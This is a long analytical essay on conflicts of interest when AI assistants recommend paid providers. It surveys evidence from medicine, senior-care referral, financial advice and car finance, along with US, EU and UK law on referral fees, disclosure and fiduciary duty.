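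Part of the increase may have been legitimate. A doctor who expects to need more scans has a good reason to buy a scanner, and some patients may get a useful scan sooner when the machine is in the building. But it is hard to see why the need for scans would rise by two-thirds among these doctors while it fell among the rest. The office estimated that doctors with a stake ordered about 400,000 more scans in 2010 than they otherwise would have, which cost Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, about $109 million.

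Employment also affects where patients go. Baker, Bundorf and Kessler (2016), in *The effect of hospital/physician integration on hospital choice*, found that patients were much more likely to choose a hospital if it owned their doctor's practice. They were also more likely to choose a high-cost, low-quality hospital if it owned the practice. An assistant whose company owns a medical practice, as Amazon does, combines both situations.

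### A referral service for senior care

A Place for Mom, the largest American referral service for senior housing, may be the closest human equivalent to a referral chatbot. Its advisers talk to families about an older relative's needs and suggest facilities. The service is free for families, and the company is paid by the facilities.

Kentucky Health News' *Nursing-home referral service does not inform users about violations* summarises a May 2024 *Washington Post* investigation of the service. The company did not independently assess facilities' records or tell families about citations for neglect. In 28 states that publish inspection reports online, inspectors had cited more than a third of its most highly recommended facilities for neglect or substandard care within the previous two years, many of them more than once.

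That figure alone doesn't show that commissions lowered the quality of the recommendations. If inspectors had cited 40% of all facilities in those states, the recommended ones would have been slightly better than average. The finding about disclosure doesn't depend on such a comparison. Families would surely want to know about a citation for neglect, and the company could have told them because the reports were public.

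The company told the *Post* that it encourages families to do their own research and make an informed decision. JCA's *Senior Care Referral Site Omits Neglect Findings* reports that the company also claimed on its website that its advisers' pay does not depend on which community in the network a family chooses. ASHA (2024), an association of senior-housing companies, replied to the *Post* that the newspaper's coverage dwelt on a very small number of tragic cases in an industry serving well over a million people a year. This may be a fair complaint about the coverage, but it doesn't justify omitting a facility's citations from a recommendation.

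Even if the claim about advisers' pay is true, the company has an interest in the outcome. In June 2024 the American senator Bob Casey (2024) disputed the company's description of itself as unbiased in a letter to its chief executive. According to Gettysburg Connection, he criticised it for showing families fewer than half of the options available nationwide, and said facilities passed the referral costs on to residents. An adviser might therefore choose fairly from the list and still miss the best facility, as happened when dermatologist A was left off the candidate set.

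Casey also accused the company of encouraging families to spend more than they could afford. Senior Resource's *Senate Investigates Reputable Senior Placement Service Used by Thousands* reports that he cited the company's published answers to facilities' questions, in which it told them not to worry if they charged more than a family's stated limit. A family's first figure is sometimes a guess, so showing a slightly more expensive place can be reasonable, but the service should tell the family that the place exceeds its budget. Casey added that the same answers described practices that barred or limited families who wanted to use Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

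### Whether stricter duties worked

In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers who advise on retirement accounts to a fiduciary standard, which requires them to put the client's interests first. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of variable annuities fell by 19% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion, and sales of those with high expenses fell by 52%.

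The department issued the final rule only in April 2016, so this drop in sales came before anyone had to comply. Brokers and insurers apparently changed their behaviour in anticipation. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses after the proposal, which a general loss of interest in annuities would not explain. Some customers may have switched to cheaper annuities. If expensive annuities made up more than about 37% of sales at the start, sales of the others must have risen, because the 52% fall in sales of expensive ones would alone have cut the total by more than the actual 19%. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, so this episode offers little evidence about the effects of a permanent duty.

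Courts in some American states held brokers to a fiduciary duty, while courts in others did not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used this difference to measure the duty's effect, drawing on records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying out at a later date. It found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. On $100,000 invested for ten years, an annual return of 4.25% instead of 4% is worth about $3,600 more.

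The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. Whether this is bad for customers depends on why firms stayed away. Good advisers leave along with bad ones if legal paperwork raises every firm's costs, but the worst advisers have the most reason to leave if the duty makes only poor advice more expensive to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, stricter versions of the duty kept improving the quality of advice over the range they considered, despite the compliance costs.

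Britain went further and, from the end of 2012, banned advisers from accepting payment from providers for recommending investments such as pensions, annuities and unit trusts. The ban did not cover mortgages or most insurance. In a 2014 review for the British regulator, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales shifted away from products that had previously paid high commissions. One would expect this shift if the commissions had been influencing the advice.

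The main objection to the ban is that poorer customers lost access to advice. Commissions had spread the cost of advice across everyone who bought a product, whereas a separate fee of several hundred pounds is hard to justify for someone with £5,000 to invest. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the British Treasury and the regulator, reported that the share of firms requiring clients to have more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

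These figures make the objection plausible, but they don't establish how much of the change the ban caused. Britain began requiring higher qualifications for advisers at the same time, which also raised the cost of advice, and the rules applied to the whole country, leaving no region for comparison. Poorer customers had also paid for advice before the ban, through the charges on their investments. Some of the advice they lost may have been poor, but some would have been useful help with a pension, which a cheaper investment does not replace.

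*The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to think that bans on conflicted fees achieve less than they seem to. In its model, advisers compete for customers who differ in how much they know, and a ban improves the information customers receive but leaves their overall welfare unchanged. The higher returns under American fiduciary duties suggest that customers do sometimes benefit, although returns are only part of welfare and a fiduciary duty is not the same as a ban.

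### How an AI assistant differs

Unlike a human adviser paid on commission, a language model earns no personal income from a sale, which probably explains why raising the commission had so little effect on most models in the flight experiments. The conflict remains because the company still earns the money. A Place for Mom described much the same arrangement, in which advisers gained nothing from a particular choice but facilities paid their employer.

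The company's concern for suitability therefore matters more than the model's. A doctor who gives bad referrals may lose a patient she has known for years, or even her licence. The assistant's company loses nothing if a user never learns that a better dermatologist existed. But a single scandal could cost it far more than any local broker could lose, so its concern for suitability, w, could be large for errors that the press might discover and close to zero for the rest.

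An assistant also applies one policy to millions of people. Each estate agent in Massachusetts decided separately which homes to show, so a seller who offered a low commission could still find an agent willing to show the home. A provider that an assistant ranks poorly is at a disadvantage with all of the assistant's users. The assistant's operator can also use its size to demand higher fees, which the clinic model leaves out because the clinics set the commissions themselves. But a single policy is also easier to correct. Britain had to change the habits of thousands of advisers, whereas an operator can remove the weight on fees from its ranking code in an afternoon.

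The British objection about access is also weaker for AI assistants. Human advice is expensive mainly because it takes hours of a qualified person's time, while an assistant can answer one more question at very little cost. Free assistants still need revenue, but it could come from subscriptions or separate advertisements instead of referral fees.

Finally, researchers can test an assistant far more thoroughly than they can test a human adviser. The testers who visited financial advisers could not consult the same adviser twice, once with a commission at stake and once without. An auditor with access to an assistant can ask it about the same rash a thousand times and change only which dermatologist pays. The result may not hold for long, though, because the operator can change the system prompt at any time.

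## Laws on disclosure and payment for referrals

Some laws let a provider pay for a referral if the user is told about the payment, while others prohibit the payment even when it is disclosed. In the United States, the same $40 booking fee can be legal, illegal or legally uncertain, depending on whether the user books a doctor, a lawyer or a mortgage broker, and sometimes on who pays the professional's bill.

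### Paid rankings presented as objective

The broadest American disclosure rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in almost every trade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice can be deceptive even if the misleading claim is only implied or the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

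The FTC applied this rule to LendEDU, a website that compared loans and insurance. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the site described its rate tables, star ratings and rankings as "objective", "honest" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged that companies could pay for higher rankings and ratings, and that LendEDU falsely denied that compensation affected its information. The commissioners voted 5 to 0 to accept a settlement that required the company to pay $350,000. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter described paid placement in supposedly neutral rankings as increasingly common, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *LendEDU to Settle Alleged FTC Marketing Law Violations*.

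If an assistant added dermatologist B's $60 fee to B's score and then called B the best match for a user's rash, it would be doing much the same thing as LendEDU. The law is less clear about an assistant that lists B first and makes no claim about how it chose. In letters about a similar question for search engines, in 2002 and 2013, FTC staff reasoned that people expect search results to reflect relevance, so a search engine should clearly mark results that someone paid to move up. The 2002 letter also recommended disclosing paid inclusion, in which a website pays to be in the index but doesn't gain a better rank. A referral network that admits only doctors who pay is similar. In a 2023 blog post, the staff applied the same reasoning to chatbots and wrote that people should know when an AI product is steering them to a provider because of a commercial relationship.

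Staff letters and blog posts don't bind a court, but they indicate how the FTC would probably argue. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, define a clear disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. About half of users in the experiment by Tang and colleagues overlooked the "Sponsored" icon, so it probably wouldn't meet that definition.

### European and British rules

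Since May 2022, the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has specifically banned search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. This practice is on the directive's blacklist, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone. The directive covers services as well as goods and defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. The order in which a chat answer lists three dermatologists should therefore count as a ranking.

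The ban on undisclosed paid placement covers indirect payment, such as a higher commission in return for a better position, so an assistant must disclose that a dermatologist pays $60 per booking instead of $40 in order to come first. Ordinary listing fees don't count, so the ban doesn't apply if every dermatologist pays $40 and none gets a better position for it.

The ban also applies only to answers to a search query. A request for dermatologists near a postcode is clearly a search query, but a question about an itchy rash may not be. If it isn't, a regulator could still use the directive's general rule against hiding a commercial purpose, but it would have to show that the omission was likely to affect the user's decision.

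EU Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that depend on platforms. It requires marketplaces to explain in their terms what mainly determines ranking and how payment can affect it. Dermatologist A could learn from those terms why B ranks higher, but a patient is unlikely to read them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, so companies should check its status before relying on it.

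The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and identify who paid for it. It also prohibits them from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, including health data. Legislators wrote these duties for services that publish other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot that writes its own answers doesn't clearly fit that description, though a marketplace that supplies the doctors it refers users to may.

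The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative design and other online practices. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the older rules on unfair commercial practices in April 2025. It prohibits misleading omissions and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2019, under the older rules, six hotel booking sites promised the authority that they would tell customers when commission affected search results. An assistant that ranks clinics by commission raises the same concern. The next section covers the British ruling on hidden car-finance commissions,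 which is more about loyalty than advertising.

### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

A 2025 Utah law regulates advertising by mental health chatbots (Utah Legislature, 2025). Such a chatbot may advertise a specific product or service in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to recommend the product.

The law also bars a company from using what the user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the company may not use this information to customise an advertisement either, and that each violation can cost up to $2,500. These limits address a problem that labels can't solve, because someone who writes about panic attacks at two in the morning is an easy target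 for a therapist's advertisement even if it is marked "Sponsored".

A general assistant that also answers questions about rashes and leases may fall outside a law on mental health chatbots. The law also doesn't stop a chatbot from recommending help from a licensed professional, as the National Law Review points out. That exception is sensible because some users urgently need a therapist. But suppose a user mentions panic attacks, and the chatbot responds by suggesting a particular therapist who pays $40 per booking. The company could call this a permitted recommendation, while a regulator could call it an advertisement chosen from the user's input.

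### Doctors and the Anti-Kickback Statute

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for referring a patient to a service that a federal health programme, such as Medicare or Medicaid, may cover. It also applies to payments for recommending or arranging such a service. Courts have applied the statute even when inducing referrals was only one purpose of a payment. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and a convicted company can no longer do business with the federal programmes. Both sides are liable, so if a dermatologist pays an assistant's company $40 for booking a Medicare patient, the dermatologist and the company both take a legal risk.

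Zocdoc's fees fall within this statute, but the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services has assured the company, in an advisory opinion on its specific arrangement, that it won't face sanctions for them. The inspector general issued *Advisory Opinion 19-04* in September 2019 to a technology company that later identified itself as Zocdoc, according to Manatt's *OIG Advisory Opinion Permits Charging Per-Click and Per-Booking Fees*. The opinion describes a plan to show patients in federal programmes a booking directory and sponsored advertisements. Doctors would pay per click or per booking for the directory, and per click or per view for the advertisements.

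The inspector general had traditionally disfavoured per-click fees because they can encourage unnecessary care. Jones Day's *OIG Approves Online Directory's Per-Click Fees, Signaling Growing Acceptance of Healthcare Technology* (2019) lists the safeguards that made Zocdoc's fees acceptable. Zocdoc would set the fees in advance, at no more than fair market value, and charge the same regardless of the patient's insurance. It would not be a healthcare provider, recommend particular doctors or rank doctors by how much they paid. Anyone could use the directory, and Zocdoc would tell patients that doctors paid to be listed and label advertisements conspicuously.

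The inspector general later issued the same company a second opinion, HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04 (Favorable)* (2023). It states in a footnote that some of the company's practices may have differed from those the company had described in 2019. If they differed in a way that mattered, the first opinion would not protect them. The inspector general also relied on the company's own description for the second opinion and did not independently investigate it.

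The 2023 opinion covers doctors who set a monthly limit on what they spend. Zocdoc had been removing these doctors from search results once they reached the limit. It proposed to keep showing them to patients who had federal insurance or did not say how they were insured, with a note that the doctors might have appointments outside Zocdoc. These patients' search results could then include more doctors than those of privately insured patients searching for the same appointment. Zocdoc's promise not to filter doctors by what they pay also applied specifically to patients with federal or unspecified insurance. The inspector general cautioned that the ranking algorithm could still learn to rank doctors lower if they had set a limit, which would be inconsistent with that promise.

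The assurance depends heavily on facts that may change when a patient books through an assistant.

| What the inspector general relied on | On Zocdoc's own site | In an assistant that triages and books |
|---|---|---|
| No express recommendation of a particular doctor | The patient chooses from a list | The assistant may pick three and put one first |
| The patient makes the first contact | The patient comes to look for a doctor | The user may have asked only about a rash |
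| No promotion of a specific service | The listing advertises a doctor | The answer may suggest a particular test or treatment |
| Patients learn that doctors pay | A notice on the site | The assistant must pass the notice on |
| The company is not a healthcare provider | True of Zocdoc | Untrue of an assistant whose owner runs a medical practice |

None of this makes a booking through an assistant illegal. But an advisory opinion protects only the company that requested it, and the 2023 opinion describes a marketplace that patients reach through Zocdoc's website and mobile app. A company that received a share of the fee for its assistant's bookings could not rely on that opinion and would need its own. The statute also covers indirect payments, so passing the money through Zocdoc would not by itself exempt it.

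A different directory had obtained a favourable opinion in 2021. As Holland & Knight (2021) explain, it listed home care providers who paid a monthly fee and told users prominently that the results included only those who paid. If none of them matched a search, the directory would show providers who hadn't paid. An assistant could easily copy this fallback, so that a user who can't find a dermatologist who pays would learn of one who doesn't. The fallback would not help her if a dermatologist who pays is available but one who doesn't is better.

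Courts have also limited what counts as a payment for referrals. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man whose company sold orthopaedic braces and paid marketing firms to find Medicare patients. The firms advertised the braces and sent prescription forms to the patients' own doctors, who decided whether to sign and often refused. The court held that the payments were for advertising because the firms had no real control over the doctors' decisions. A company that runs an assistant could argue that it too is only advertising, since the user decides whether to book. But the user may be relying on the assistant for the judgement that the doctors supplied in *Sorensen*.

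The Anti-Kickback Statute doesn't apply when no federal programme could pay for the care. The Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018 extends a similar prohibition to private insurance, but only for laboratories, addiction treatment facilities and recovery homes. Congress passed it after brokers took payments to send people with addictions to particular facilities. A $40 fee from an addiction clinic is therefore risky even if the patient has private insurance, while the same fee from a dermatologist may be legal unless state law prohibits it. California, for example, bars licensed health professionals from paying for patient referrals regardless of who pays for the care.

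### Lawyers and paid matching

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.2, which states adopt in their own versions, prohibits a lawyer from giving anything of value to a person for recommending the lawyer's services. A lawyer may still pay the reasonable cost of advertising and the usual charges of a non-profit or officially approved referral service.

The official comment on the rule also lets a lawyer buy leads online, as long as the seller does not recommend the lawyer. A lawyer may not pay a seller who gives the impression of making the referral without payment, or of having analysed the person's legal problem to decide which lawyer should receive the referral. An assistant that reads a user's foreclosure notice, asks about her income and then suggests a lawyer gives the impression that it chose the lawyer by analysing her problem, which is usually true.

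In 2016, Avvo, a website that rates lawyers, launched a service that sold legal help at a fixed price. Avvo passed the full price to the lawyer, then charged the lawyer a separate "marketing fee" that rose with the price. In 2017, New Jersey's ethics committees concluded that this was a referral fee and an improper division of the legal fee, since the cost of an advertisement wouldn't normally depend on what the client paid. New York's state bar association reached a similar conclusion the same year. It reasoned that Avvo's ratings and satisfaction guarantee amounted to a recommendation, and that the marketing fee was partly a payment for that recommendation. Avvo closed the service in 2018.

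A flat $40 per booking avoids one of these objections because it doesn't rise with the legal fee, but it doesn't avoid the objection about recommendations. The rule binds only lawyers, so the bar would usually discipline the lawyer rather than the assistant's company. Months could pass before anyone complained that an assistant was recommending lawyers who pay for placement.

California also regulates the referrer, requiring companies that refer people to lawyers there to be certified by the state bar. In *Jackson v. LegalMatch.com* (2019), a California appeals court held that the matching site LegalMatch was making referrals when it sent people's requests to lawyers by location and field of law, even though it exercised no judgement about their legal problems. It would be even harder to argue that an assistant is only advertising if it does exercise such judgement.

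England is more permissive. Solicitors can generally pay for referrals if they tell the client, except in personal injury cases, where such payments have been banned since 2013.

### Mortgage brokers and neutral comparison

American mortgage law is the strictest of the three about steering. Section 8 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) prohibits giving or accepting a fee for referring business connected with most home loans. Congress passed it in 1974 because kickbacks were raising what buyers paid for services such as title insurance. A company may still pay for goods and services it actually receives, but a referral doesn't count as either.

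In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act's ban on referral fees to websites that compare mortgages. Under its opinion, *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X); Digital Mortgage Comparison-Shopping Platforms*, a website's operator violates the ban if the site uses or presents information about providers in a way that isn't neutral, this steers the consumer towards some of them, and the operator receives a payment at least partly for the steering.

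The full opinion, published in the Federal Register (2023), applies these conditions to several cases that an assistant could easily reproduce. In the first, a platform asks for the user's location, loan amount and credit score, promises to find the "best match", and then presents the highest bidder. In the second, lenders pay to take turns in the top position. The platform still violates the law, because a user who has just entered her details would think the first lender suited her best. In the third, the operator collects a borrower's details, then calls to tell her she'll be "in good hands" and transfer her to a lender chosen only because it was the first to respond to an alert.

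The opinion also rejects several defences that an assistant's company might try. Steering is still illegal if the company charges every lender the same fee or discloses the payment. The company also cannot defend itself by saying that a complex algorithm produced the ranking, because the operator should know whether its platform is neutral. In contrast, the Anti-Kickback Statute requires proof that someone acted knowingly and willfully. If a model learned in training to favour paying providers without anyone intending it, the company would therefore have a better defence for referrals to doctors than to mortgage brokers.

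A platform may charge lenders a reasonable fee for a neutral comparison, such as a table sorted by annual interest and charges. An assistant that showed ten brokers this way and let the user choose would be in a stronger legal position than one that suggested a single broker. But a payment of $40 per booking would still raise questions about whether it was for the table or for referring the client.

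The opinion remains in place, although the bureau has withdrawn much of its other guidance. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* withdrew 67 documents in May 2025, but not this one. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed it as active in April 2026, and the bureau's page for it carried no notice of withdrawal in July.

The bureau did withdraw a statement on comparison tools for other financial products, a difference that Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB rescinds 67 guidance documents* (2025) described as interesting. The withdrawn statement, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (CFPB, 2024), expressly included chatbots. It stated that a comparison tool could break the law against abusive practices by steering people who reasonably relied on it to act in their interests. People could reasonably rely on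 a tool in this way because it claimed to be objective, or simply because it matched them with products based on information they provided. The circular did not object to advertisements clearly separate from the comparison.

The statute that the withdrawn circular interpreted is still in force, and state attorneys general can enforce it. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But a company now faces less risk of federal enforcement. In the withdrawal notice, the bureau announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. In February 2025 it had also dropped a case against Rocket Homes, which it had accused two months earlier of paying real estate agents to steer buyers to an affiliated lender.

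Private lawsuits only partly fill the gap. A borrower can sue under RESPA for three times what she paid for the service. However, the opinion cites a federal appeals court that would not let borrowers sue over a referral scheme that deprived them of fair competition but did not raise their costs. Someone whom an assistant steered to a worse broker at the same price might therefore be unable to sue, although a government agency still could.

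### The same $40 for three professionals

Suppose an assistant asks a user about her problem, recommends one professional and receives $40 from that professional when she books. The table shows the main American payment rule for each booking. Disclosure rules also apply to every booking.

| Professional | Who pays for the service | Main rule on the $40 | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Medicare or Medicaid | Anti-Kickback Statute | Risky without strong safeguards or an advisory opinion |
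| Dermatologist | The patient or a private insurer | State law | Legal in some states and prohibited in others |
| Addiction clinic | Public or private insurance | Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act | Risky whoever insures the patient |
| Lawyer | The client | State versions of Model Rule 7.2 | The lawyer generally may not pay |
| Mortgage broker | The borrower or the lender | RESPA, section 8 | Probably illegal, even with disclosure |

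The results differ because the laws protect different things. The Anti-Kickback Statute protects public money and patients from unnecessary care, so it matters whether Medicare could pay the dermatologist. The lawyers' rule protects the profession's independence and its clients from misleading advice, so how the client pays doesn't matter. RESPA protects home buyers from inflated costs and distorted competition, which is why it covers both the broker and the assistant's company.

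These purposes don't correspond to how much the user could lose. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient with private insurance as much as a patient on Medicare. Treating them differently makes sense in a statute about federal spending, but an operator that followed only the legal minimum in each case would apply stricter standards to some users than to others with the same rash.

Who pays the $40 also matters. If the user paid for help finding a professional, the three payment rules would ordinarily not prohibit the payment, because the professional would not be buying the referral. If a marketplace paid it out of the fees it collects from professionals, the professionals would still be paying indirectly. A company can't assume that a marketplace's contract with its doctors settles whether the company may take a share.

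Paid recommendations of investment advisers, by contrast, can be legal. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that took full effect in November 2022, an adviser may generally pay someone for an endorsement if that person discloses the payment and the resulting conflict of interest. An assistant could therefore comply with this part of the rule by telling a user that an adviser pays $40 per booking, but the same disclosure would not make a mortgage broker's payment legal. The rule for investment advisers protects users less than the one for mortgage brokers, because disclosure did little to help people discount advice in the experiments.

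### When an advertisement becomes a recommendation

The rules for all three professions are more lenient when a company displays professionals than when it picks one. In all three, one sign of picking is that the company appears to have considered the person's own situation. Under the mortgage opinion, a "best match" based on the borrower's details is an implied endorsement. The comment on lawyers refers to an analysis of the client's problem, and the inspector general relied on the absence of any express recommendation to patients.

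AI triage is designed to base its suggestions on the user's situation, such as how long her arm has itched, whereas a newspaper advertisement for a dermatologist reaches readers whether or not they have a rash. A disclaimer that the assistant does not recommend any particular provider would probably not help much, because the mortgage and legal rules depend on the influence or impression that the answer creates.

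A lead seller that sends a foreclosure case to any nearby property lawyer can comply with the lawyers' rule more easily than an assistant that reads the homeowner's documents and finds a lawyer who knows foreclosure law. The assistant's referral is more useful to the homeowner, but the rule discourages it because payment could corrupt the judgement she relies on, and she would find that hard to detect. A company can avoid the conflict by giving the tailored recommendation and refusing the lawyer's payment.

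The rules also address which professional the user reaches much more than whether she needs one. An assistant could present every mortgage broker neutrally and still be too quick to suggest refinancing, because it earns $40 from any of them. The inspector general's concern about unnecessary care comes closest to addressing this, but the safeguards in the advisory opinions mostly concern how Zocdoc sets its fees and displays doctors. Zocdoc's patients have usually decided to see a doctor before they search, whereas an assistant may help a user make that decision. A regulator could argue that telling a user she needs a dermatologist, when a fee influenced the answer, is deceptive under the FTC's general rule. The regulator would have to prove what the assistant would have told her without the fee.

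A company could keep its advertising further from its advice by selling only labelled advertisements outside the answer. The withdrawn 2024 circular treated such advertising as a separate matter if it was visually distinct and the operator didn't present it as a recommendation. Utah's law shows why the separation may need to extend to the user's data as well. If the advertising system uses a user's messages about a rash to select a dermatologist, she may reasonably take the advertisement for part of the advice, even in a separate box.

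## Whether the assistant owes a fiduciary duty

The rules on referral payments depend on the professional's trade, so a $40 fee may be legal from a dermatologist and illegal from a mortgage broker. A fiduciary duty depends on the relationship between the adviser and the person advised. The law holds a fiduciary, such as a trustee, a solicitor or a company director, to a duty of loyalty. If the company running an assistant were the user's fiduciary, it could not keep a fee from either professional without the user's informed consent.

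Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that AI assistants generally do not owe users a fiduciary duty at present. The dispute is over whether courts could find such a duty in existing law and, if they can't, whether legislators should create one.

### What loyalty requires

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the standard American account of agency. Courts often follow it, although no legislature enacted it. An agency relationship arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent must then act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.

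If the assistant's company were the agent of the user with the rash, it could not accept $60 from dermatologist B for referring her, because an agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal. It also could not deal with her on B's behalf or use her description of the rash for an advertiser's purposes.

Her consent could permit any of these things, but only if the company acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her, and disclosed every fact it knew or should have known would reasonably affect her judgement. The consent would also have to cover a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line saying the company "may earn a commission" would probably not disclose enough, because it omits the amount and doesn't mention dermatologist A, who suits her better and pays nothing.

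A fiduciary can breach the duty without harming anyone. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict.

This standard is much stricter than asking whether payment changed the ranking. A company that ignored fees when ranking the dermatologists would rank them correctly but still breach the duty by keeping B's $60. The same is true of a company that charged them $40 each.

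### How the duty arises

A fiduciary is usually someone who has undertaken to act for another person, has discretion over some part of that person's affairs, and is justifiably relied on to keep the undertaking. Courts and scholars disagree about how much each element matters. The fullest recent discussion is the UK Supreme Court's judgment on car loans, *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), which treats the undertaking as decisive.

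In the court's view, trust and vulnerability don't create a fiduciary duty. A customer may trust a plumber to do a job properly and be unable to check the work, but the plumber becomes a fiduciary only if he takes on a role that involves setting aside his own interests. He can do this without saying so expressly or even realising it, because a court judges the undertaking objectively from his conduct and the circumstances.

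The duty can also cover only part of a relationship. The court quoted a judge who said in 1911 that an errand boy is a fiduciary for the change he has to bring back. By the same logic, a company could owe a user loyalty when its assistant chooses her doctor but not when it writes her a poem.

### The car-finance judgment

In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided three joined cases, each involving a car buyer who needed credit, a dealer who arranged it and a lender who paid the dealer a commission. According to the court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), most car buyers use credit, and lenders and dealers very often disclosed such commissions only partly or not at all.

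One of the buyers, Mr Johnson, bought a second-hand Suzuki Swift for £6,499 in July 2017 and borrowed all but £100 of the price. The dealer gave him a document that listed 22 lenders and presented a loan as the product that "best meets your individual requirements". But the dealer had agreed to offer all its credit business to one of those lenders, FirstRand, before approaching any other. FirstRand paid the dealer a commission of £1,650.95, 26% of the amount Johnson borrowed and 55% of what he paid in interest and fees. The paperwork mentioned that the dealer might receive a commission, but not how much, and Johnson didn't read it.

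The buyers sued the lenders. In English law, anyone who bribes a fiduciary must pay the amount of the bribe to the person the fiduciary was supposed to serve, even if that person can't prove a loss. The buyers could therefore recover the commissions if the dealers were their fiduciaries. The Court of Appeal had ruled for them in 2024, partly because they trusted and depended on the dealers. It also held that a duty to give disinterested advice was enough for a bribery claim, even if the adviser was not a fiduciary.

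The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that any onlooker would have seen that the dealers were still trying to sell cars at a profit. Arranging a loan was part of the sale, like supplying a roof rack, and the dealers had no authority to commit customers to a loan. They had never promised to put their own interests aside. Some had said they would look for the most suitable loan, but the court distinguished this from a promise of selfless loyalty. A dealer who said this and didn't do it might be liable for breach of contract or misrepresentation.

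The buyers' lawyer argued that the dealer and the customer were opponents while they bargained over the price, but were on the same side while the dealer looked for a loan. The court found this division unrealistic because there was no sale until the customer accepted a loan. If he refused the terms, the dealer might have to lower the price of the car.

The court reasoned that the parties were dealing at "arm's length", with each side pursuing its own interests. In an exchange on a law academics' mailing list that included Neil Foster, one contributor agreed with the result but objected that this reasoning assumes its conclusion, because a relationship is not at arm's length if one side owes the other loyalty. Company directors and commercial agents also work for money, yet they owe loyalty. The better reason for the result is that everyone could see the dealer was the seller.

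### Why one borrower still won

Johnson recovered the commission under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. Once a borrower alleges unfairness, the lender has to disprove it. The court held that an undisclosed commission doesn't automatically make a relationship unfair, but that the large size of this one was a powerful sign of unfairness. The court also gave heavy weight to the dealer's concealed agreement with FirstRand, because the dealer's document falsely suggested that the dealer had chosen the loan from a panel of lenders.

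His failure to read the documents counted against him but did not defeat his claim. He was commercially unsophisticated, and the sentence about commission appeared among a mass of other terms. The court ordered FirstRand to pay him the £1,650.95 with interest.

He didn't have to show that the commission had raised his own payments. The trial judge had found that he already had the lowest interest rate available through that dealer and would have paid the same without any commission. The Supreme Court said the lender must have recovered the cost of commissions through its charges to borrowers, including him. A patient whose dermatologist pays a booking fee is in a similar position, because the fee may not show up in her own bill.

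The judgment therefore left lenders exposed to many other claims. RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* reports that the British financial regulator consulted on an industry-wide compensation scheme in October 2025. However, section 140A covers only credit, so a user might be able to rely on it against a payday lender that an assistant steered them to, but not against a dermatologist.

### An assistant that offers to help

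Some of the facts that defeated the car buyers would be different for an assistant, depending on who runs it.

| Fact that mattered to the court | Car dealer | Clinic chain's own assistant | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer see the commercial interest? | Yes, the dealer is selling the car | Usually, if it carries the chain's name | Often not |
| Is the advice a service in its own right? | No, it is part of the sale | Mostly not, because the chain sells appointments | Often yes |
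| Has the company promised to put its own interests aside? | No | Probably not | Depends on what it tells users |
| Can it commit the customer legally? | No | Possibly, by booking for her | Possibly, by booking for her |

The clinic chain's assistant is close to the car dealer, because a patient who asks it for a dermatologist can expect to hear about the chain's own. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify, because the user with the rash didn't come to buy anything and may not know that anyone pays for bookings. The court observed that an undertaking of loyalty is hard to imply when a party's financial interest is *known or apparent*. That reason for denying the duty doesn't apply when the fee is hidden, but hiding a fee doesn't in itself establish an undertaking of loyalty.

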